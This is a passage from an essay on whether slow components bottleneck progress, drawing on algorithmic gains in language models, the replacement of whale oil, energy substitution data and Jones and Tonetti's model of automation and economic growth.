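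They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't suit the modern parts around it. Someone who tested each part this way would overestimate how much each had contributed to a century of progress. But the size of the discrepancy depends on how it is measured. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

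In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported a similar result from a larger experiment on data and methods. Its researchers combined seven training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of training text from the same period. Better text reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The researchers considered the two gains mostly independent because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

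However, points on a test and savings in computing power are different measures. The two separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but the researchers estimate that the newest recipe and text together give 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Even the upper end of their error range gives 20-fold. Improving both parts was well worthwhile, but it gained much less than multiplying the separate gains would predict.

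The experiment used small models, which benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. It also covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers note that many gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers or actions.

### A new design and the scale it needs

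Swapping components of a small transformer could explain less than a tenfold gain, far short of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the design it replaced, which reads a text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used for training, A is a constant, and α (alpha) measures how quickly the error falls as C rises. The minimum is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text exactly. α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

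Because of this small difference, halving the error above the minimum takes about 1,700 times as much computing power for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with computing power. It needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computing power used in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77 times. In 2014, Hanson had never seen this kind of gap between architectures.

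Gundlach and colleagues identified a second improvement that depends on scale, a change in how developers divide computing power between model size and training text. It involved no new component. Under Kaplan scaling, a 2020 rule named after its lead author, a developer with ten times the computing power would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model, the developer would increase both roughly 3.2 times.

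The estimated gains at 2023 budgets multiply, so their shares of the total come from their logarithms:

| Source of improvement, 2012–2023 | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The last group includes an estimated twofold gain from dividing layers into experts, so the many refinements to the transformer's other components contributed very little. Better data, which the estimate leaves out, may explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

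The total is much less certain than the ranking. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. Changing the difference between the two values of α by up to 25% in either direction, with the curves held fixed at the scale of the experiments, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers have worked much harder on learning how to scale transformers.

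Maxwell's argument about speeding up parts applies well to Gemini's matrix routine, because speeding up the routine could never save more time than it originally took. Accumulated improvements are not limited in this way. They made modded-nanoGPT 31 times faster, but that took dozens of people almost two years, and gains measured separately can shrink when combined. The transformer changed how much a model learns from additional computing power, so its benefit kept growing for years as budgets rose. It was a single invention, but it replaced the design of every layer, so in Maxwell's terms it improved almost all the components at once.

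Such changes are rare, and small experiments can miss them. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla rule makes almost no difference to a training run of 10^19 arithmetic operations, the largest size in the podcast's experiment. It gives a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22, the 2023 budget in the table. Five-minute runs like those in autoresearch use far fewer than 10^19 operations, so an agent relying on them would have had no reason to keep the rule. Karpathy proposes testing the most promising ideas on progressively larger models, but this works only for ideas that already look promising on small ones.

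Developers also need enough computing power to use a better method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training, and any further advance in algorithms has to wait until developers have more computing power.

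## Whale oil and fossil energy: how economies got around scarce inputs

Developers who run short of computing power have to wait for more or manage with less. Economies have often faced the same problem with raw materials. As one example of how they got around it, the commenter who replied to Maxwell cited mineral oil replacing whale oil.

### Lamp fuels before petroleum

American whalers sold two main oils. Sperm oil, from sperm whales, burned brightly and lubricated light, fast machinery. Ordinary whale oil, from baleen whales, was cheaper, smelled worse, and was used in household lamps and heavy machines such as locomotives. In 1846, the United States had 735 of the world's 900 whaling ships, according to History News Network's *They Used to Say Whale Oil Was Indispensable, Too*.

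Demand for sperm oil and ordinary whale oil grew quickly. In *Product Markets*, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997) estimate that the American economy grew tenfold between 1800 and 1860 and that its stock of machinery grew sixteenfold. Whalers could not keep up with demand. Their output of sperm oil peaked at about 5 million gallons a year in the early 1840s and had halved by the late 1850s. Output of ordinary whale oil peaked a few years later, at 8.3 million gallons a year, and then fell by a quarter. Between the late 1830s and the early 1850s, the price of sperm oil rose by about 70% after inflation, and the price of whale oil nearly doubled. Davis and colleagues attribute the industry's rising costs mainly to the labour market, so sailors may have been in shorter supply than whales.

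Buyers already had alternatives to whale oil. Camphene, a purified turpentine sold from the 1830s, gave a bright, odourless light but sometimes exploded. Soap makers in Cincinnati found a way to turn lard into an oil that flowed well in lamps. Seven American cities had some gas lighting by 1840, and 34 more had it by 1860. Some gas companies at first made gas from rosin oil or whale oil, and many switched to coal in the late 1840s. In the 1850s, manufacturers began to sell kerosene, an oil distilled from coal.

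Davis and colleagues used census and trade records to estimate what Americans spent on the main products. Their figures leave out candles and camphene:

| Sales in the United States, millions of dollars | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Refined whale and fish oils | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Lard oil and other animal oils | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Coal oil | 0 | 6.4 |
| Gas | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Total | 10.7 | 26.5 |

The share of whale and fish oils fell from 67% to 21% in ten years, but their sales fell by only 22%. The substitutes mostly supplied new demand that the whalers could not have met. Petroleum played almost no part, because Edwin Drake did not drill the first commercial American oil well, in Titusville, Pennsylvania, until August 1859.

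### Scarcity, cheapness and a tax

High prices clearly helped the early substitutes. In January 1851, the whalers' trade newspaper complained that the price of whale oil had "forced many substitutes into the market". But some substitutes became cheaper for reasons unrelated to whales. Engineers in England had developed coal gas in the eighteenth century, and gas became much cheaper in New York after an 1846 tariff change lowered the duty on suitable British coal from $1.75 to 40 cents a ton.

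Scarcity explains much less about petroleum. Unrefined whale oil had already fallen from 79.5 cents a gallon in 1856 to 48.5 cents in 1859. The drillers at Titusville knew they could make a cheap lamp fuel and cared little about any shortage of whale oil, according to Financial History (2021). Wholesale prices in Philadelphia, which Davis and colleagues collected, show how cheap it became:

| Refined oil, dollars per gallon | 1850s | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s |
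|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm oil | 1.63 | 2.65 | 1.63 | 1.02 |
| Whale oil | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Lard oil | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Petroleum | – | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation, which was high during the Civil War. In its first six years, the petroleum industry produced more oil than American whalers did between 1816 and 1905.

Some historians think this story gives markets too much credit. Environmental History's *The whale oil myth surfaces again* argues that the government created the oil industry by taxing its main competitor, a mixture of turpentine and alcohol that many lamps burned. The tax on alcohol rose to about $2 a gallon during the Civil War. The tax on kerosene was 10 cents, according to the University of Houston's *whale oil myth*.

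The tax ruined the alcohol fuels. It added about $1.50 to a gallon that had cost around 50 cents, assuming three quarters of the gallon was alcohol. The size of their earlier market is less clear. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *camphene to kerosene lamps* says distilleries supplied at least 90 million gallons of alcohol a year for lighting by 1860, which would have been worth tens of millions of dollars. The census recorded only $2.6 million of camphene and burning fluid, a gap that is hard to explain even if the census counted some lamp alcohol under distilling. Petroleum was selling wholesale for 19 cents by the 1870s, so it would probably have won without the tax, though more slowly.

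The commenter's example therefore combines two events. Rising prices first brought in several substitutes about as good as whale oil. Then somebody found a product so cheap that it would have replaced whale oil even without a shortage.

### Where substitution was slow

Replacing whale oil as a machine lubricant took longer. Coal oil and petroleum were poor lubricants on their own, and the best mixtures contained sperm or whale oil. Refiners could not make high-quality lubricants from mineral oils alone until the mid-1880s, about 25 years after Drake's well.

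Sperm oil survived even longer in a few special uses. Manufacturers treated it with sulfur and added it to gear oils and automatic transmission fluids until the United States banned imports in 1970, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Whale Oil*. One candidate replacement was jojoba, a desert shrub whose seeds contain a wax very similar to sperm oil. *Extreme—Pressure lubricant tests on jojoba and sperm whale oils* (1979) found that sulfur-treated jojoba oil worked as well or better. A jojoba-based transmission fluid followed in 1986, according to Jalopnik's *How Whale Oil Helped Cars Survive Before Modern Lubricants*. People kept driving automatic cars between the ban and 1986, so other fluids must have been good enough.

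Chemists took between 9 and 16 years to replace sperm oil once the ban gave them a reason to try. Few people had a reason while the oil was legal and available, so it would be wrong to conclude that chemists needed a century.

Getting around one shortage can also cause another. Baleen whales supplied oil and whalebone, which manufacturers valued for its strength and flexibility. As the market for whale oil shrank, fewer ships went out, and whalebone became scarce. Its inflation-adjusted price rose twelvefold between the early 1850s and the early 1890s, until new materials replaced it too.

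### Four ways around a scarce input

The reply to Maxwell groups together several ways people deal with a scarce input, which differ in speed and in what they require.

People can replace a scarce input with something else. This is quickest when a substitute is already on sale and does the same job. In 1845, the physicist Michael Faraday found that lamps burning rapeseed oil gave one and a half times as much light as lamps burning sperm oil, and burned one and a half times as much oil (*Faraday to Jacob Herbert 9 October 1845*). A gallon of either oil therefore gave the same amount of light, so a buyer could choose the cheaper one. In the United States, the physicist Joseph Henry had most lighthouses switch to lard oil, and he wrote that this saved the government at least £10,000 a year (*Joseph Henry to Faraday 3 November 1866*).

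People can also use less of a scarce input, though they still need some. The Argand lamp of 1782 had a hollow wick that let air reach the flame from both inside and outside, so the oil burned more completely and gave more light. Tag, in *Lighthouse Lamps Through Time*, reports that the American government paid more than $20,000 in 1812 for a rough copy, partly because trials had shown that it used little oil. But the copy's badly made wick wasted fuel, and most lighthouses kept the design until the late 1850s.

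Another option is to make the same input in a new way. Distillers first made kerosene from coal and then from petroleum. After the 1970 ban, inventors applied for a patent on a synthetic sperm oil with nearly the same physical properties as the natural oil. Developing a new method requires more knowledge than switching to an existing product, but users do not have to change their machines.

Finally, inventors can direct their research towards whatever is scarce or expensive, which economists call directed innovation. It can produce substitutes, machines that use less of the scarce input, or new ways to make that input, but nobody knows in advance which it will produce, or when. In the 1850s, animal and vegetable lubricants were running short, so the U.S. Chemical Manufacturing Company tried to extract a lubricant from coal. The resulting coal oil was an inadequate lubricant by itself but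 became the leading lamp oil.

### Fossil energy since 1949

A few stories about whale oil can't show how much directed innovation changes the elasticity of substitution, σ. Energy data are better because they cover decades of prices and use, including several sharp price increases. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) uses American data to study how an economy responds to scarcity. Their 2019 working paper of the same title gives the details.

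They combined oil, coal and natural gas into one measure of fossil energy, and treated capital and labour together as the other input. Their formula is the constant-elasticity formula with an efficiency term for each input:

output = [(1 − γ)(A × X)^ρ + γ(B × E)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here X is the combination of capital and labour, E is fossil energy, and γ is energy's weight. A and B measure how efficiently the economy uses each input. When σ is close to 0, output is the smaller of A × X and B × E. More workers and machines then add nothing to output unless the economy also gets more energy or uses it more efficiently.

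American data fit a year-to-year σ very close to 0. Fossil energy cost about 3% of output in 1949. Its share jumped with the oil shocks of the 1970s, fell from 1981 to the late 1990s and then rose again, closely following the price. If σ had been 1, firms would have cut their energy use enough to keep the share constant. Instead, they kept using nearly as much and paid more. Two statistical methods give estimates of about 0.05 and 0.005 for σ, far below the 0.5 of Maxwell's programmer.

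With σ this low, B is almost the same as output per unit of energy. B grew by only 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973, and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. At the later rate, the economy can produce twice as much from the same energy after about 28 years.

The same economy can be this rigid and this flexible because one measurement covers the equipment people already have, where the proportions are nearly fixed, and the other includes equipment they could invent. If a factory owner's furnace needs a certain amount of gas for each tonne of steel, the owner can respond to a higher gas price only by paying it or making less steel. Over the following years, engineers can design a furnace that needs less gas, and the owner can buy one when the old furnace wears out. In one version of the model, letting firms choose which efficiency to improve raises σ from below 1 to exactly 1, which removes the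 ceiling on output.

Saving energy takes researchers away from other work. As B sped up in the 1970s, A slowed down. Near the model's long-run balance, an extra 1.4 percentage points of yearly growth in B lowers yearly growth in A by about 0.1 points. In the model's projections, energy's share of output eventually settles at just under 7% while consumption grows by 1.9% a year. If research did not respond to scarcity, the share would approach 100%. These projections are uncertain, because estimating the trade-off from slower movements in the data doubles the long-run share to about 14%, and the model assumes a fixed total amount of research and no new sources of energy.

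Prices may also explain less of the change in 1973 than they seem to. Energy efficiency began to improve faster around 1970, slightly before the first oil shock. A shift from manufacturing to services could account for some of the change, although efficiency within manufacturing shows a similar, less pronounced break. Känzig and Williamson (2025), in *Unraveling the Drivers of Energy-saving Technical Change*, confirm that price shocks encourage energy-saving innovation and crowd out other kinds. But they also find that the shocks cause economic downturns, and that energy saving came mainly from sudden efficiency gains that price shocks do not explain.

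### Waiting time and the price signal

Whether a scarce input holds back the whole system depends on how long people can wait. Lamp owners could change fuel within a few years because other fuels were already on sale. Makers of lubricants took decades, and the American economy took about 28 years to double its output per unit of fossil energy. Workarounds that slow are fast enough for an economy that grows by a few percent a year. But if the other parts of an AI system improved tenfold in a year, a scarce component would hold the system back almost completely unless a workaround arrived about as quickly. There may also be no workaround. Histories of successful substitution are a biased guide to how often one exists, because industries that never grew for lack of some material leave historians little to study.

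An AI system would also need some equivalent of a price. A price shows how much one more unit of an input is worth, and it rewards anyone who can supply or replace that input. Developers can imitate the first function fairly easily by giving one module more computing power, measuring how much the system's score improves, and repeating this for every module. Economists call the value of relaxing a limit in this way a shadow price. Training a neural network already involves a similar calculation of how much a tiny change to each of its adjustable numbers would reduce the error.

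These signals cover only small changes to an existing design. For larger changes, somebody had to try something different. Nobody could have worked out from the price of sperm oil that coal would yield a good lamp fuel, and no calculation of this kind inside an LSTM would have produced the transformer.

High whale oil prices rewarded many people for looking for substitutes. Soap makers, turpentine distillers and gas engineers all won customers from the whalers, each using knowledge the whalers lacked. A module inside an AI has no such competitors unless its developers, or the AI itself, create them. The developers or the AI would also need a reliable way to score the competing modules. If nobody can measure whether a new planning module makes better plans, the system has no shadow price for planning, and research could easily go to whatever is simplest to measure.

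## The United States economy since 1950: faster machines and slower people

The reply to Maxwell was about whole economies, whereas whale oil and fossil energy are single inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, quadrupling every 70 years. Whether this refutes the argument about modules depends on where the growth came from. Maxwell's reasoning fails for economies if producers could do without whatever improved slowly, but economic growth is an example of what Maxwell described if they had to improve nearly every part in turn.

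In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how much of American growth came from automation, then use the result to forecast the effects of AI. They have revised the paper several times and still call the March 2026 version preliminary.

### Two ways of doing every task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy produces output from a large set of tasks, such as tilling soil, painting cars and managing a factory. The tasks combine through the constant-elasticity formula, with the elasticity of substitution, σ, set at 0.3. Tasks therefore substitute for one another less easily than under Amdahl's law, which corresponds to 0.5. Every task is needed, so a factory that can paint any number of cars still can't sell them without engines. Economists call such tasks weak links because the scarcest of them limits total output,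 much as in the O-ring model.

Within a single task, however, people and machines can replace each other completely:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

Firms use whichever method is cheaper. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite, but they have always had to till. Similarly, people replaced whale oil with other lamp fuels but still needed light.

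In this model, automation means that a firm moves a task from workers to machines. The move itself doesn't raise productivity, because the firm makes it as soon as the machines cost the same as the workers. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than the workers would have.

Real replacements don't always happen so smoothly. Stockfish gained about 90 Elo points at once when its developers replaced their hand-written evaluation with a neural network that was already much better. The switch also brought the kind of gain Jones and Tonetti describe, because the network could improve through further training, while experts had to refine the old formula by hand.

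The model strictly divides tasks between people and machines, so a better computer improves only the tasks that computers already do. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this simplification may make growth look slower than it will be. People often work on a task together with AI. If they do the tasks that hold back the economy this way, better AI makes them more productive at those tasks.

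Workers can still benefit indirectly, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, slides, May 2026), there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

### Why tasks seem to be complements

One of Jones and Tonetti's two reasons for choosing a σ well below 1 is the large literature on how easily machines and other capital can replace labour. A survey of that literature found an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those figures include some switching of tasks from workers to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

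The other reason is that information technology's share of income has fallen. If σ is below 1, something that becomes vastly cheaper should take up a shrinking share of spending. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of private business income that went to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% by the early 2020s, even though businesses were using far more computing power than in 2000.

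Computers surely took over more tasks after 2000, which by itself would have raised their share. Their share fell instead, which is good evidence that σ is below 1, though we can't tell from it whether σ is 0.3 or, say, 0.6. In an essay with the same title as the slides, Jones explains the limit in everyday terms: computers can invert a matrix, a standard mathematical calculation, extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

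### Freezing automation in 1950

Economists measure technical progress by total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour, better-educated labour and more capital do not explain. In American private business, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income × machines' lead)

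The lead is the number of percentage points per year by which machines improved faster than people at their respective tasks. The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything else, such as better products. With the figures for private business, the equation becomes

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + (0.35 × 3.6%)

The lead is at least 3.6 points and the baseline is at most −0.1%, so the faster improvement of machines accounts for essentially all the growth. A baseline around zero is more plausible than it sounds, because the data count better education separately, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

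The equation also shows that improving machines at a fixed set of tasks adds less and less, because those tasks become cheap and their share of income falls. Amdahl's law similarly limits the gain from speeding up a module that is already fast. In the real economy, however, firms kept giving machines new tasks, and capital's share of income was 42% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had never automated another task after 1950. By 2023, the machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and 87% of the productivity growth would have been lost. They repeated the calculation for several industries, in most cases with a later starting year:

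| Sector | Automation frozen in | Actual productivity growth per year | Machines' lead, points per year | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |

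The last two columns are minimums. The loss is larger for private business as a whole than for the industries, mainly because the freeze lasts longer. The computer industry would have lost the least relative to its growth, because its baseline may be as high as 9.0% a year. Much of its progress may therefore have come from improvements that helped every task at once. Maxwell set Moore's law aside as an outlier for a similar reason.

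Taken at face value, these figures partly support both sides of the original argument. People did get around the slow parts of the economy, as argued in the reply to Maxwell. But they did it task by task over 73 years, and even very large improvements in the tasks already automated by 1950 would have achieved little if people hadn't gone on to automate others.

The 87% figure is for an imaginary economy where nobody reacts to the freeze. Jones and Tonetti keep machines and people improving at their actual rates, but acknowledge that research would presumably shift. That shift would have made the true loss smaller. If firms could not have automated more tasks, inventors would have had good reason to look for better ways for people to do them, just as expensive oil led engineers to save energy.

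### ChatGPT's estimate of automation

No government agency records what share of an economy's tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but decided to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

They first had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today. They then asked it how far firms had automated each task at points about ten years apart, allowing partial answers such as 35%. The average over all tasks is the automated share, which for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

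It is hard to know how good these estimates are. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The paper's printed instructions to ChatGPT for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task, which must be left over from the agriculture version. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

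The March version shows how the results for private business change under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Machines' lead, points per year | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, with half the automation rate | 0.1 | no figure given |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. The loss grows with σ because Jones and Tonetti can't observe the machines' lead directly. They infer it from the other data, and the higher the σ they assume, the larger the lead has to be to fit those data. The larger lead outweighs the easier replacement of one task by another, which should make a freeze less harmful.

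The last row matters most. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum lead of machines over people nearly vanishes. We can estimate the missing figure because the growth lost in a freeze equals the drop in machines' share of income multiplied by their lead. Even if the share fell from 42% to zero, a lead of 0.1 points would reduce growth by only about 0.04 points a year, out of 1.2. The guaranteed loss would be a few percent instead of 87%. The true loss could still be large, but we could no longer infer that from the data.

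The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. They say future research should test the assumption.

### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Suppose that machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks. The constant-elasticity formula gives the effect on total output. Its exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative if σ is below 1. If we divide the tasks into those that become infinitely productive and all the others, the formula says

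output^ρ = first group's term + other tasks' term

In a competitive market, each term's share of this sum equals that group's share of costs. Let s be the first group's share. As its output grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. The other tasks' term remains, and it made up 1 − s of the original sum. Therefore

(new output / old output)^ρ = 1 − s

and solving for the gain gives

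new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law.

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For a larger example, Jones and Tonetti take all the work that somebody could do remotely on a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of national income, and they assume that half of this goes to such work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of this work would multiply output by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19, a gain of only 19%.

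The result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = one third) | Nineteen tasks out of twenty (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones now seems to use a lower σ. Conversable Economist reports another calculation from his essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

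All these figures leave out one of the two reasons the commenter gave for expecting economies to get around a bottleneck, that progress in one place frees resources for another. The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which means assuming that the office workers AI replaces do nothing. If all the labour and capital once used for cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks, and were as productive there as what was already in use, those tasks would have 1.5 times as many inputs. Total output would then be multiplied by 1.5 × 1.19, a rise of about 78%. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the gain would start nearer to 19% and grow as people retrained and firms reorganized.

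Even with a permanent bottleneck, the one-time gain could be large. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu considered what would happen if regulation, or customers' preference for human work, kept AI out of a large part of the economy. They thought this was a relatively weak argument against explosive growth, because output could still rise massively before reaching the new limit. The right-hand column of the table supports their view if σ is 0.5 or more. If σ is 0.2, automating 95% of the economy only doubles output, which would take 35 years at an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year.

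### From past automation to forecasts

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, and the resulting ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Firms then automate more tasks, output grows, and more money is available for research. They call this cycle a flywheel. Ideas also become harder to find. In their equation,

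new ideas ∝ research spending / (existing ideas)²

so each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same spending produces a quarter as many new ones.

They simulate two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether firms can eventually automate every task or 3% of tasks will always need people.

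In the second future, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Shortly before 2060, income becomes infinite unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income can't be infinite, so the equations must stop applying before then. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical rate. The dates need some adjustment, because a later break from the historical rate would presumably delay the explosion.

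The estimates have changed with each revision. In January, Jones and Tonetti expected output in 2060 to be 19% above its previous trend, compared with 13% in the March version. Their January work had no scenario based on the computer industry. According to Balsinde's summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future*, infinite income is about two centuries away even if machines can do everything. In the slides Jones presented in May, growth is only slightly faster than in the March version if past patterns continue. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth is much faster than in that version, reaching 13% a year by 2040 rather than just under 10%.

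What separates the two futures is the strength of the flywheel. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ (phi), which is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1. People improve by an assumed 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, including population growth. An automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives a Φ of about 2.

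A more exact calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for the first, cautious scenario, which is surprisingly close to the threshold. Growth in that scenario would reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. Halving the automation rate lowers Φ to about 0.57 in the rough formula, and growth in income per person would then settle at about 1.3% a year. Both the forecast and the history depend on ChatGPT's estimates.

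### Aiming research at the bottleneck

Coey disputes several assumptions behind these forecasts. In the model, every new idea raises the productivity of machines by the same percentage at every task, so inventors can't concentrate on the tasks that hold back output. Coey expects strong economic incentives to push research towards those tasks.

The history of fossil energy supports this objection, but Jones and Tonetti's model partly accounts for it. They fit the model to the actual pace of automation since 1950, a period when firms were already directing research at expensive tasks, so their forecast implicitly includes a normal amount of directed innovation. For the objection to still apply, AI would have to make research better directed than it used to be, which is possible if AI systems can search for solutions to a bottleneck more cheaply than people can.

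Coey also doubts that the equation for new ideas will stay the same, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, making accumulated knowledge less of a burden. If doubling the stock of ideas then halved the yield of research instead of quartering it, and nothing else changed, Φ in the cautious future would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode there too. Nobody can yet estimate the new value from data, and Coey offers only anecdotes that research is becoming easier.

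### AI as a new kind of worker

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. A task's output would then be the sum of what machines, people and digital workers produce. The supply of digital workers would depend on investment in AI, not on population, so it could grow much faster than the supply of people.

Adding a third term changes little by itself, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. The forecast would change if digital workers differed from earlier machines in what they can do. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines become steadily less suitable as firms reach the last tasks left to people, a pattern they fitted to decades of single-purpose equipment. A digital worker that could do any computer-based job would take over many tasks at nearly the same time, though not physical tasks such as repairing a roof.

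Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects robots to fill that gap. In July 2026, he predicted that robots would match a typical person at general-purpose labour by about the end of the decade, and that the economy would grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario in Jones's newer results reaches 13%. Jones and Tonetti mention tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

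McCluskey accepts most of the model and thinks it would produce his own forecast if it used his assumptions. He objects to using the historical automation rate because the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. This is a fair criticism of the cautious future. His alternative relies on METR's measurements of the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Those tasks are mostly software work, and McCluskey assumes that the trend carries over to physical work.

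McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output. This holds in the model if machines can do everything, because output then depends only on the number and quality of machines. But he expects other limits after 2030, such as energy, and σ matters again for any scarce input. Fossil energy had the lowest σ of any input examined so far.

McCluskey attributes almost all of the disagreement to different views on how soon capable robots will arrive. This disagreement may not be typical. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

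### The questions the model can answer

Jones and Tonetti's model is best suited to conditional questions. Given a pace of automation and a value of σ, it shows how much the remaining tasks slow growth and how long it takes before automating them makes a visible difference. The model cannot predict how fast AI will take over tasks, because that pace is an input taken from history or from the computer industry. It also cannot settle whether some tasks will always need people, because Jones and Tonetti assume the answer one way or the other.

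It does explain how an economy can grow many times over when its tasks barely substitute for one another. Producers keep every task but change who or what performs it. An AI system might similarly keep all its modules and move their work, one module at a time, to methods that improve quickly. If σ between the modules were as low as 0.3, the largest gains would come late, when few slow modules remained.

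The economy took 73 years to go from 33% automated to 81%, but the model doesn't require an AI to take as long to upgrade its own modules. To estimate the AI's pace, we would need to separate ideas about AI from all other ideas. As Coey points out, the model has only one stock of ideas and one research budget, so it cannot represent AI research speeding up while the rest of the economy continues as before.

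## AI research at OpenAI in 2026: faster tasks and the pace of the whole

A laboratory that builds AI is also a system, and its components are the tasks its researchers do. During 2026, AI agents made some of those tasks much faster. OpenAI has published data on how far this has gone at the company.

### Six phases of research

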